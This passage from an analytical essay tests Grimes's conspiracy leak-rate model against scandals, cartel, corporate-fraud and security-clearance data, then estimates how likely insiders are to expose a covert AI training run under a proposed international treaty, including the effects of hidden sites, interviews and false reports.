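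### Does a 40-year secret refute the model?

Hagen presents the Tuskegee study as a simple proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid, not just as a reason to change an estimate. He accepts the count of 6,700 people for the sake of argument, which would mean that a conspiracy of several thousand lasted four decades. Given that precedent, he argues, no analysis could justify dismissing a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age unless something important has changed since. He thinks the main change is that conspirators have learned to be more careful.

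The model can be checked against this case. At the repaired PRISM rate of 3.85 × 10⁻⁶, the chance that 6,700 people keep a secret for 40 years is

exp(−6,700 × 40 × 3.85 × 10⁻⁶) = exp(−1.03) ≈ 36%

At the pooled rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of surviving that long is 10%. The model gives only probabilities, so an event with a 10% or 36% chance cannot refute it. Such long survival is, however, evidence against high leak rates. At 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the top of the pooled interval, the chance would be about 0.1%, and at the FBI rate it would be practically zero.

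Hagen's practical conclusion is better supported than his proof. Under Grimes's own model, a secret shared by 6,700 people has a 36% chance of lasting 40 years, so even without any appeal to precedent, 40 years of silence is weak evidence against a theory that involves that many people. The precedent does not extend to much larger conspiracies, however. Even at the lower Tuskegee rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, the chance that 411,000 people would keep quiet for 40 years is less than one in a billion billion.

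### Three estimates or none

In the comment thread that nmrqip started on the journal's website, Robbins objected that nobody could extrapolate a general value from three rates so far apart. Tol also found the data too thin but granted that standards of proof vary.

Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were an improvement because there had been none before. He added that Grimes had used the lowest of them, that the paper discussed how hard p is to estimate, and that later work could supply more values.

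Using the lowest value is a fairly good defence against overestimating the leak rate. If all three programs shared one rate, each estimate from the one-half rule would have an even chance of being too high. The lowest would be too high only if all three were, which happens one time in eight. Grimes's choice would therefore be conservative with a probability of 7/8, even though none of his estimates is a lower bound by itself.

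The defence fails if leak rates differ between programs, as Robbins's objection implies and Grimes expects. The lowest of the three rates is then just the rate of one program that leaked fairly slowly, and many others could leak more slowly. Bauch is right that three estimates are better than none for working out an order of magnitude, provided the new program resembles the old ones. But the estimates don't justify giving failure times to two decimal places, such as 3.68 years for a moon-landing hoax.

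### Adding more cases

Bauch hoped for more values, but Grimes reused his old rate in the best-known sequel, the COVID-19 paper, and fitted no new scandals.

The figures already given allow a fourth case, the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program, which lasted about 4.2 years before The New York Times revealed it. If all 30,000 staff count, as they do for PRISM, this adds 126,000 person-years. Four exposures in 476,500 person-years give a rate of 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year. The interval narrows only a little, to between 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and even that overstates the gain in precision because two of the four cases come from the same agency.

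Small scandals, such as Watergate, which Grimes left out of the fit, would have a much bigger effect. If a modeler added ten scandals that each involved 30 people keeping a secret for a year, they would contribute ten exposures but only 300 person-years, and the pooled rate would rise from 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The result depends on how many small scandals the modeler includes, and a larger sample would not fix that without a rule for choosing cases.

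*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) draws on ten times as many cases as Grimes used, to inform the design of an office that would handle reports about AI. If 30 exposed programs shared one leak rate, and each had a reliable headcount and duration, the 95% interval would run from about two-thirds to 1.4 times the estimate. The paper also notes a dramatic increase in the number of tips that the US Securities and Exchange Commission receives. If people's willingness to report changes that much, a rate fitted to cases pooled across decades may be out of date.

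Another approach is to count leaks across a whole government instead of collecting scandals. US agencies report suspected criminal leaks of classified information to the Department of Justice, and the Federation of American Scientists published the yearly totals that the department released:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of leaks | 44 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 18 |

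The federation considers these figures generally indicative of the number of separate leaks each year. They add up to 278, an average of about 40 a year, which is enough to test whether leaks arrive at a constant rate. If they do, as in a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts should be close to their mean. Here it is 3.4 times the mean, and a constant rate would produce a spread at least this wide only about 0.2% of the time. The year 2015 stands out most, with fewer than half the average number of reports. Changes in how readily agencies report leaks, or in how many people have access to secrets, could explain part of the variation.

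Turning the totals into a rate per person requires a headcount. If four million people were cleared for classified information (a round number for illustration), 278 reports in seven years would be about 10⁻⁵ per person per year, with a statistical margin of about ±12%. That is close to the pooled rate from the three scandals, but the two figures measure different things. The government total covers leaks of any classified fact, most of which do not expose a hidden program, and each cleared person may know hundreds of such facts. It also excludes leaks that agencies failed to notice or chose not to report. To estimate the leak rate of a single program, a modeler would need to know how many of the 278 leaks concerned that program and how many people knew about it.

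## Correcting for secrets that were never exposed

Researchers can fit leak rates only to scandals that have come out. The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen reports and extends, points out that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. So nobody can say what fraction of conspiracies come out. Hagen applies this to the three scandals in the 2016 paper, which he calls a potentially biased sample. He adds that covert operations presumably go on all the time, while leaks that foil them seem fairly rare.

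Coady also argues that an exposed conspiracy hasn't necessarily failed, since many plots need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. Whether a plot succeeded doesn't affect the leak rate, which concerns when the secret comes out.

Grimes expected his cautious choices to more than make up for this bias, and pointed to how quickly Watergate came out. But Watergate, like the other scandals, is in the record because it was exposed, and a similar plot that nobody uncovered would be missing.

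Grimes's cautious choices protect his estimate less than he thought. Counting whole staffs lowers his leak rate, but he also counts NASA's whole staff, which cancels the effect. His other cautious choices put his rate at about half the pooled rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶. Each hidden program adds person-years without adding an exposure, so two hidden programs as large and as old as PRISM would lower the pooled rate to about his. Eighteen would cut it tenfold. Nobody outside the government knows how many such programs exist, if any.

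### How large the bias can be

Suppose that 1,000 programs start at the same time, each with a true hazard of 1% per year, and that a researcher looks back after 20 years. The chance that a program has come out by then is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, so the researcher knows of about 181 programs. With h for the hazard and W for the length of the window, the average time these programs took to come out is

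1/h − W/(e^(hW) − 1) = 100 − 20/0.2214 = 9.7 years

Fitting the constant-rate model to these cases alone gives a hazard of 1/9.7, or about 10% per year, which is ten times too high.

The fitted hazard is close to 10% a year for almost any low true hazard. About ten of the programs are exposed in the first year and eight in the twentieth, so the exposures are spread almost evenly over the window. The average time to exposure is therefore close to W/2, where W is the length of the window, and the fitted hazard is its reciprocal, close to 2/W.

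| True hazard per year | Window, years | Share that come out | Average years to exposure | Hazard fitted to exposed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% | 10.0 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 9.7 | 10.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 63% | 8.4 | 12.0% |
| 20% | 20 | 98% | 4.6 | 21.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 4.9 | 20.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 18.7 | 5.4% |

The fitted hazard rises by only a fifth when the true hazard rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, but it roughly halves when the window doubles. The bias fades only when nearly every program has been exposed.

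The bias is larger if programs start at different times. If they start at a steady pace over the 20 years, the recent ones can be in the sample only if they were exposed quickly, so the average time to exposure drops to 6.4 years and the fitted hazard rises to about 16%.

### Putting the survivors back

The bias disappears if the researcher also knows about the programs that stayed secret. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the researcher knows that the program stayed secret for at least W years but not when it will be exposed. An exposure after T years contributes h × exp(−hT) to the likelihood, and a program that is still secret contributes exp(−hW), the probability of staying secret that long. The value of h that maximizes the likelihood is the number of exposures divided by the total years of secrecy across all programs, exposed or not. In the example, the 181 exposed programs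 contribute about 1,750 years and the 819 still secret contribute about 16,400, which gives 181/18,150, or the correct rate of 1% a year.

Declassification can supply some of the survivors. If a government reveals a program after 30 years and nobody had leaked it before, the program contributes 30 years of survival. Suppose ten programs leaked after an average of 12 years and another 40 stayed secret until the government declassified them after 30. The ten leaks alone give a hazard of 10/120, or 8.3% per year. Including the other 40 as survivors lowers it to 10/1,320, or 0.8%. Counting the declassifications as leaks would give 50/1,320, or 3.8%, which is also too high because nobody leaked those programs.

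Conspiracies discovered by outsiders need the same treatment. Hagen mentions COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups, as one that insiders did not expose. A fit of the leak rate would count it as having gone without a leak until the day outsiders found it.

Declassified programs are still a selected group, because the government chooses what to release. It may have withheld the most embarrassing programs or destroyed their files. A leak rate that includes declassified programs is less biased than one based on scandals alone, but it describes only the kind of secret that a government eventually declassifies.

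If the survivors are unknown, the data are truncated, and the researcher can try to correct for this with mathematics alone. The correction divides each exposed program's likelihood by the chance that it would have come out within the window at all:

h × exp(−hT) / (1 − exp(−hW))

The best estimate is the hazard at which the predicted average time to exposure equals the observed average. For an average of 9.67 years in a 20-year window, that is 1%, the correct value. But the estimate depends entirely on how far the average falls below ten years, half the window, and it is zero if the average is ten years or more. Even with all 181 exposed programs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the hazard itself. With three exposed programs, the best estimate would be zero almost half the time.

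The same correction can be applied to Grimes's three scandals, assuming that he could have used each of them if it had come out at any time up to 2016, and that the headcounts would have stayed the same until then. The windows are then nine years for PRISM, 69 for Tuskegee and 24 for the FBI laboratory. The best estimate of the leak rate falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a ninth of the pooled rate, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The dates of these scandals are therefore compatible with people almost never leaking, provided that enough other programs are still hidden. This means that Coady's objection holds for this dataset, and Grimes's reply does not refute it.

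### Price-fixing cartels

Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, but they have hundreds of cases. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) gives the most cited estimate, which is that US federal authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance per year of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy. The estimate is based on the durations of 184 cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 1988.

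*Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) explains the method and applies it to Peru. The model assumes that cartels form at one constant rate and end at another, and its likelihood contains a term for those that ended outside the period on record. If cartels had been forming for long enough before the record began, this term becomes negligible, and the estimated rate at which cartels end is 1 divided by their average duration. From an initial sample of 63 agreements that Peru's competition authority penalized between 1992 and 2024, the paper estimates a rate of 18% to 31% per year. Estimates in the earlier studies it reviews, from the United States, the European Union and Spain, range from 10% to 23%.

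Dividing by the average duration causes less error for cartels than in the example of the 1,000 programs. Known cartels last about six years on average, so a few decades of data are enough to include long-lived cartels as well as short-lived ones. For secrets that last 100 years on average, the same method would need centuries of data.

But these figures are not really detection rates, as Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, demonstrate. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because it collapses on its own, for instance when a member starts undercutting the others. Let c be the yearly chance of collapse and d the yearly chance of discovery. If these are the same for every cartel, the average duration is

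1 / (c + d − cd)

for discovered and undiscovered cartels alike. Discovery removes the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the discovered ones are a fair sample of the rest. Their durations reveal how fast cartels end, but they can't separate c from d.

If collapse and detection together end 17% of cartels per year, possibly none collapse and the authorities eventually catch them all. Or 16% could collapse and 1% be caught each year, in which case about 94% escape. Cartel durations would look the same in both cases, which is a mathematical version of Coady's objection, and a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them. Peru's authority sets fines by dividing the illegal gain by the chance of detection, so if it mistakes the rate at which cartels end for the rate at which it catches them, its fines will be too low.

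If cartels differ from one another, even the estimate of how fast they end can be biased, and researchers have disagreed about the direction. Bryant and Eckard suggested that cartels that get caught tend to be shorter-lived than undetected ones, while others argued that very short cartels vanish before anyone notices them. Harrington and Wei find that both can happen. Easily discovered cartels are short-lived and overrepresented in the data, which makes cartels look less durable than they are. Unstable cartels also end quickly, but because they are underrepresented, they bias the estimate toward longer lives.

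To measure the net bias, they let c and d vary between cartels and fitted the model to 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985. The records end in 2004, so a cartel that formed in 1985 could appear only if it lasted 20 years or less. The likelihood accounts for this truncation for each year of formation. They estimated that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in any given year, with a range of about 14% to 20%. The average duration of discovered cartels, 5.8 years, was at most 10% too long or 15% too short.

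That is more reassuring about cartels than about secrets in general. Harrington and Wei chose assumptions that exclude a sizeable group of cartels with almost no chance of collapse or discovery, because such a group would make the average duration infinite. Their model therefore rules out the perfectly kept secrets that Coady is worried about.

They also found that their estimates depended on the long-lived cartels. When they dropped the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years, the remaining cases added almost nothing to what they had assumed. When they instead dropped the 103 cartels formed in every second year, the estimates barely changed. A leak rate fitted only to recent scandals would have the same weakness, since the data would include no long-lived secrets.

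Some countries used to allow cartels but required them to register, so the number of cartels was known. Harrington and Wei cite a study of legal manufacturing cartels in Finland from 1951 to 1990, which found that only 4% ended each year. But legal cartels did not risk prosecution, so their longer duration doesn't show how long illegal ones last undetected.

In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) borrowed a method ecologists use to count wild animals. If an ecologist catches and marks 100 fish, releases them, and finds 20 marked fish in a second catch of 100, the lake probably holds about 500. Ormosi treated firms as the animals and convictions for price-fixing as the catches. His version follows each firm year by year and estimates the probability that it is still around to be caught and the probability that the authorities catch it. For a firm caught in the first and third of four years,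 the likelihood multiplies the chance that it survived the second year uncaught, the chance that it survived into the third and was caught, and the chance that it then either disappeared or escaped notice in the fourth.

Ormosi later published data on 588 firms in cases brought by the European Commission over 26 years. He concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. This figure is an upper bound because the method uses data only on firms that the authorities caught at least once, and firms they never catch are presumably harder to find.

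This method would not work for individual secrets, because each can come out only once. A researcher could follow agencies instead and count a second scandal at the NSA as a recapture. But that would estimate how often an agency gets caught, which also depends on how many secrets it has.

The cartel figures can give at most an upper limit on the leak rate, because they include natural collapse, investigations and complaints from customers as well as confessions by participants. They also apply to a whole cartel rather than to one person. If 20 people know about a typical cartel (a guess), a 17% yearly chance of ending means a leak rate of no more than about 1% per person per year. That limit is over a thousand times the pooled rate from Grimes's scandals, so it is too high to be of much use.

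### Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen

The most direct way to find out how many secrets stay hidden is to look for an event that exposes them whether or not anyone talks. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. All of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched them for similar fraud.

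The method needs two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny brought all of the fraud at Andersen's former clients to light. The chance of detection in normal times is then

share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so no one could have held back from fraud in anticipation of the scrutiny. For accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, their results imply about 51 cases among the Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the others (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34.

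| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor detected | 21 | 0.29 |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud in class-action lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two rows because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. At that rate, about two frauds stay hidden for every one that comes out. They estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

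The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others holds up fairly well. They were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000. In 2004–2006, once the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of detected fraud. The assumption that the scrutiny uncovered all the fraud at Andersen's clients is surely too strong, and it makes the estimated chance of detection too high. If the scrutiny uncovered only 80% of that fraud, the normal chance of detection would be 0.27 rather than 0.33.

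This comes closest to answering Coady, since it estimates the number of hidden cases. If government secrets were similar, with two hidden programs of the same size and age for every exposed one, the pooled leak rate would fall by two-thirds to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, only a little below the rate Grimes used. But secret government programs don't have the auditors and short sellers who examine public companies' accounts, so the hidden share is probably larger for governments. A comparable event for state secrets would be the fall of a regime whose successors opened all the files.

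The study measures detection by any route, not only by leaks. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, the media and industry regulators all played important parts in exposing them. The 2023 estimate is a share of frauds rather than a rate per year, and it does not account for how many people knew.

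### Rates per holder of a security clearance

A government knows how many people hold its security clearances, so the denominator of a leak rate per clearance holder includes everyone who kept quiet. An illustrative US rate, based on reports to the Department of Justice, was about 10⁻⁵ per person per year, but it covers leaks of any classified fact.

If each clearance holder knows 200 secrets and a leaker reveals one at random, the rate for any particular secret is 10⁻⁵/200, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per person per year. For a program known to 1,000 people, the chance of a leak within ten years would then be 0.05%, whereas the unadjusted rate would give 9.5%.

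The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because leakers don't choose secrets at random. A scandalous program is more likely to be leaked than an ordinary one. Someone who copies a whole archive, as Snowden did on a large scale, may also reveal hundreds of secrets at once. If every leaker did that, the rate per secret would be as high as the rate per person.

Dividing espionage cases by the number of clearance holders underestimates the rate of spying, because the number of clearance holders is known but only the spies who were caught are counted. If investigators catch one spy in three, the true rate is three times the recorded one. Spies also pass secrets to foreign governments, so the public may never learn them.

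Calculating a proper rate per secret would require a list of the people cleared for each program, including programs that never leaked. The NSA's count of 3,033 people cleared for warrantless wiretapping shows that such lists exist. A government could add up the person-years across its lists and divide the number of exposures by the total, but outsiders see a program's list only after the program has been exposed.

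## What the fitted rates imply for a training run lasting months

A government that suspects a rival of a covert training run doesn't know how many people are involved, so it has to guess N and use a value of p estimated from other secrets. At the rates Grimes fitted to three scandals, a six-month run would probably stay secret even if thousands of people knew about it.

### Six months at the fitted rates

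Papers on published AI models give some idea of how many people a training run involves. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three of these papers and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The core teams were smaller, with 85 to 712 people. The lists probably leave out suppliers' employees and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

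In the table, 200 people represent a small, closely guarded team, 1,000 an effort nearly as large as Gemini, and 5,000 a program whose secret has spread to technicians, suppliers and officials. The table uses Np as the hazard because Grimes's original formula can never give more than a 39% chance of a leak within six months.

| People in the know | Person-years | PRISM rate (4.09 × 10⁻⁶) | Pooled rate (8.6 × 10⁻⁶) | FBI rate (2.45 × 10⁻⁴) |
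|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.04% | 0.09% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 46% |

Most of these figures are low because the run is so short. PRISM was exposed after 180,000 person-years, if all NSA staff are counted, while the largest run in the table involves only 2,500.

For 1,000 people, the 95% interval around the pooled leak rate gives a chance of exposure between 0.1% and 1.2%. The interval that allows for differences between programs gives a chance between 0.004% and 98%.

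The true headcount could also be below 200. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Its guess is that a ban would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If 20,000 people did this work before the ban and their number fell in proportion to the effort, 200 to 2,000 would be left worldwide. The paper also predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect, though Baker and colleagues think some people would still have to lead the project and look after the data center. If only 20 people knew about a six-month run, the chance of exposure would be 0.2% even at the FBI rate.

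### Matching the rate to the headcount

The PRISM column understates the risk because it applies a leak rate per employee to a count of people in the know. If the rate is instead calculated for 300 people in the know about PRISM, it is 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance of exposure in the row for 1,000 people rises from 0.2% to 18%. The expected number of exposing leaks rises a hundredfold for the same training run, from 0.002 to 0.2.

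At the less hypothetical rate from the NSA's wiretapping clearances, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of exposure within six months is 1.3% for 200 people, 6% for 1,000 and 28% for 5,000. These are probably the most relevant estimates, because they use the same method of counting people for the NSA scandal and the training run. They still rest on that single scandal, which took four years to reach the newspapers.

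At the FBI rate, 1,000 people would have an 11.5% chance of revealing the run within six months. If the disclosures reached a foreign government, and it acted on five times as many of them as a newspaper would find convincing, the chance would rise to 46%.

### The leak rate needed for an even chance

The calculation can also run backwards, from a desired chance of exposure to the leak rate it requires. For a 50% chance, that rate is ln 2/(Nt):

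| People in the know | Leak rate for a 50% chance in six months | Multiple of PRISM rate | Multiple of FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 1,700 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 340 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 68 | 1.1 |

For the team of 200, the required rate is one leak that exposes the run per 144 person-years. If half of all disclosures convinced the other government, about one person in 70 would have to speak out each year. The three scandals do not rule out the required rate, since the widest interval for a typical program reaches 7.5 × 10⁻³, but they give no reason to expect it. Relying on insiders to reveal a small covert run therefore means assuming that those insiders will be far more willing to talk, or far more readily believed, than the people in the three scandals.

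### When the clock starts and stops

Six months is a guess at how long the training takes, and training may be the shortest part of the program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, and Baker and colleagues write that training commonly achieves around half of a chip's peak. At that efficiency, 10,000 H100s would pass the limit in a little over two days. In six months they could perform about 80 times as many operations as the limit allows.

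If 200 people knew about the program for only those two days, they would accumulate little more than one person-year. But a violator also needs chips and somewhere to put them. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, considered a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before an agreement takes effect. A reader's comment on the project's post *additional research for plan a* quotes an estimate that this effort could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post describes the project's modeling of covert programs as substantially uncertain. A leak during that year would come before any treaty violation, but it could make other governments insist on finding the chips before they signed.

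The number of people that construction adds depends on where the site is hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle to training under water is that large runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building is easier, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody would notice staff coming and going. The builders may never learn what such a site is for, and if so they add nothing to N. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They think satellites can find most unhidden sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000.

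Splitting the chips among many small sites would require more people. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Nobody could guarantee that all of them would keep quiet. At one technician for every 20 sites (an illustrative ratio), 20,000 sites would need 1,000 technicians. If they all understood the purpose of the network, the chance that at least one would expose it within a year would be 0.9% at the pooled rate and 22% at the FBI rate. Silence would still be the likelier outcome at either rate. Each site could also stay below the size that owners must register, so a technician who knew only a few of them might have little to report. MIRI bases its confidence that such a network would be discovered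 on whistleblowers combined with chip tracking and inspections.

To see how much the work before and after a training run matters, suppose a program lasts two years. For the first year, 300 people know about it while they divert chips and prepare a site. During the six-month run, 1,000 people know. For the last six months, 1,400 know, because others have started using the model. The number never falls, since people who leave the project still know the secret. The three phases contribute 300, 500 and 700 person-years.

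| Leaks that count | Person-years | Chance at pooled rate | Chance at FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the run only | 500 | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| At any time in the two years | 1,500 | 1.3% | 31% |
| Before the run ends | 800 | 0.7% | 18% |
| At least three months before the run ends | 550 | 0.5% | 13% |

The whole program is almost three times as likely to be exposed as the run alone, but nearly half of its person-years fall after the training has finished. A leak in that period could lead to sanctions or stop people from using the model, but it would be too late to prevent the model's creation, which is the purpose of the proposed treaty. If the other governments need three months to confirm a report and act on it, the chance of exposure early enough to prevent the model's creation falls to about the chance for the run alone. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after detection,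 so the length of that delay is unknown.

The delay could be much longer. Whitehurst's complaints took six years to become a public scandal, three times the length of this program. Grimes's three secrets each took at least five years to come out, so they aren't direct evidence of how often a secret comes out in its first six months. The figures for a six-month run therefore depend on assuming a constant rate.

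### What silence tells another government

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is conducting a covert run, and six months pass without exposure. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

probability of a run after silence = π(1 − L) / [π(1 − L) + 1 − π]

Here π is the probability of a run as judged before the six months, and L is the chance that a run would have come out by now. If π is 20%, 200 of 1,000 such situations involve a run. If L is 2.4%, as for 200 people at the FBI rate, about five of the runs come out. That leaves 195 runs among the 995 cases where nothing has come out, or 19.6%, so the government has learned almost nothing. If L is 46%, as for 5,000 people at the same rate, 92 runs come out and 108 remain among 908 cases, or about 12%.

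Lowering the suspicion from 20% to 5% requires an L of 79%. Lowering it to 1% requires an L of 96%, which for 1,000 people over six months means a leak rate 26 times the FBI figure.

A government that doesn't know the leak rate should average the chances of exposure under the rates it considers plausible. If it gives equal weight to the PRISM and FBI rates and expects 5,000 people to know, the average chance of exposure in six months is 23%, and six months of silence lowers its suspicion from 20% to 16%. Another six months of silence lowers it only to about 14%, because the first six months made the lower leak rate more likely.

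Whether a remaining suspicion of 12% is acceptable is a political question. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, according to the security website War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side proposed reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification.

The absence of a leak is stronger evidence against a secret run if someone has questioned the staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors interview AI staff, with guarantees for their safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. If inspectors interviewed 50 people who knew about a run, and each independently had a 2% chance of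 revealing it, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Without interviews, a team of 200 leaking at the FBI rate would take about 20 years to reach the same chance. If the interviews revealed nothing, the suspicion of a secret run would fall from 20% to 8%.

The 2% is an assumption. The inspectors would also have to reach people who know the secret, and a violator could keep the inspectors away from those people or coach them all to tell the same story, so that their answers would no longer be independent. Baker and colleagues concede that enough compartmentalization and loyalty might let every accomplice lie successfully.

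### False reports

False reports reduce the value of a report as evidence more than they reduce the value of silence. Suppose that in any six months there is a 10% chance of a false report that looks just like a true one, whether or not a run exists. If no report arrives, the calculation is the same as before, because the 90% chance of no false report applies in both cases and cancels out. If a report does arrive, it raises the suspicion from 20% to only 23% when L is 2.4%, and to 56% when L is 46%.

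*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will produce a flood of disinformation and noise. Even with L at 46%, a report would raise the suspicion to 27% instead of 56% if the chance of a false report rose from 10% to 50%.

A government in that position might demand stronger proof before believing a report, but silence would then be less informative. If it dismissed half of the true reports along with the false ones, L would fall from 46% to 26%, and six months without a believed report would leave the suspicion at 15.5% instead of 12%.

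Rewards may increase both true and false reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends strong incentives and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Baker and colleagues warn that money could encourage invented allegations, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a claim. That would discourage people from lying for the reward, but it would not stop a rival intelligence service from planting a story.

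## Whether leak rates from other secrets apply to AI developers

The leak rates behind these percentages come from American intelligence staff, health officials and forensic examiners. People training a forbidden AI model might be more willing to talk than those groups were, or much less willing. Only a large difference would matter, because 1,000 people would need a leak rate nearly six times the FBI figure, the highest of the three, to have an even chance of exposing a six-month run.

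*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* provides some evidence on what leads insiders to speak up. Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, who also led the study of six verification layers, drew the 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Nearly all involve famous people whose reports succeeded, so they are better evidence of why and how people speak up than of how often they do.

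### Why AI staff might talk more

Someone who thinks a secret training run could endanger everyone, including their own family, has a stronger reason to report it than a forensic examiner who notices sloppy hair analysis. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 26 had a moral motive and only eight had a financial one. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to discount whistleblowers' flattering descriptions of themselves.

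But this doesn't show that moral concern makes people likely to speak. If colleagues who stayed silent were just as troubled, moral concern would not explain who came forward. Beri and Baker looked for information about those colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish. Fear of AI could also keep people quiet. An engineer who believes that a rival country is secretly building the same system may decide that exposing her own country's work would make the world more dangerous.

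The timing of the reports is more encouraging for a government that relies on leaks. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so the risk of a leak may be concentrated in the first months after people learn a secret. Suppose 1,000 people learn of a covert run on the first day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually telling an outsider. If two-thirds of the disclosures would come during the first year, at an even pace, the chance that somebody tells within six months is 28%, compared with 5% if the disclosures were spread evenly over ten years.

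Half of the whistleblowers, though, first reported inside their own organization rather than to outsiders. At least 83% of the final reports went to outsiders, but a six-month run could be over by then. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years.

AI engineers can change jobs easily, so they might be less afraid of being fired and more willing to talk once they have left. At least 77% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases reported while they still worked for the organization, which gives little support for a surge of reports after people leave. This may be because people who are still employed are the ones who have just found out. A state program might not let its staff leave at all.

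The effect of money is harder to assess, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the evidence conflicts on whether payment weakens moral motives. Because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers, Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does, unless the penalties are very large. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

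Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty works when a regulator can fine the company. A government that has broken a treaty may never pay a penalty, so the other parties would have to fund the reward. They could also offer whistleblowers safety. Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers abroad S visas, which the United States grants to foreign informants. An engineer whose family remains at home may still find the risk too great.

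A foreign government would be unusually receptive to a disclosure, which makes the disclosure more likely to succeed, but people may be less likely to attempt it. Someone who tells a newspaper about illegal surveillance can see it as a service to her country, while telling a rival's intelligence agency would look like treason to most of her colleagues and to the courts. An international inspectorate that her own government has agreed to would remove part of that difficulty.

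### Why they might talk less

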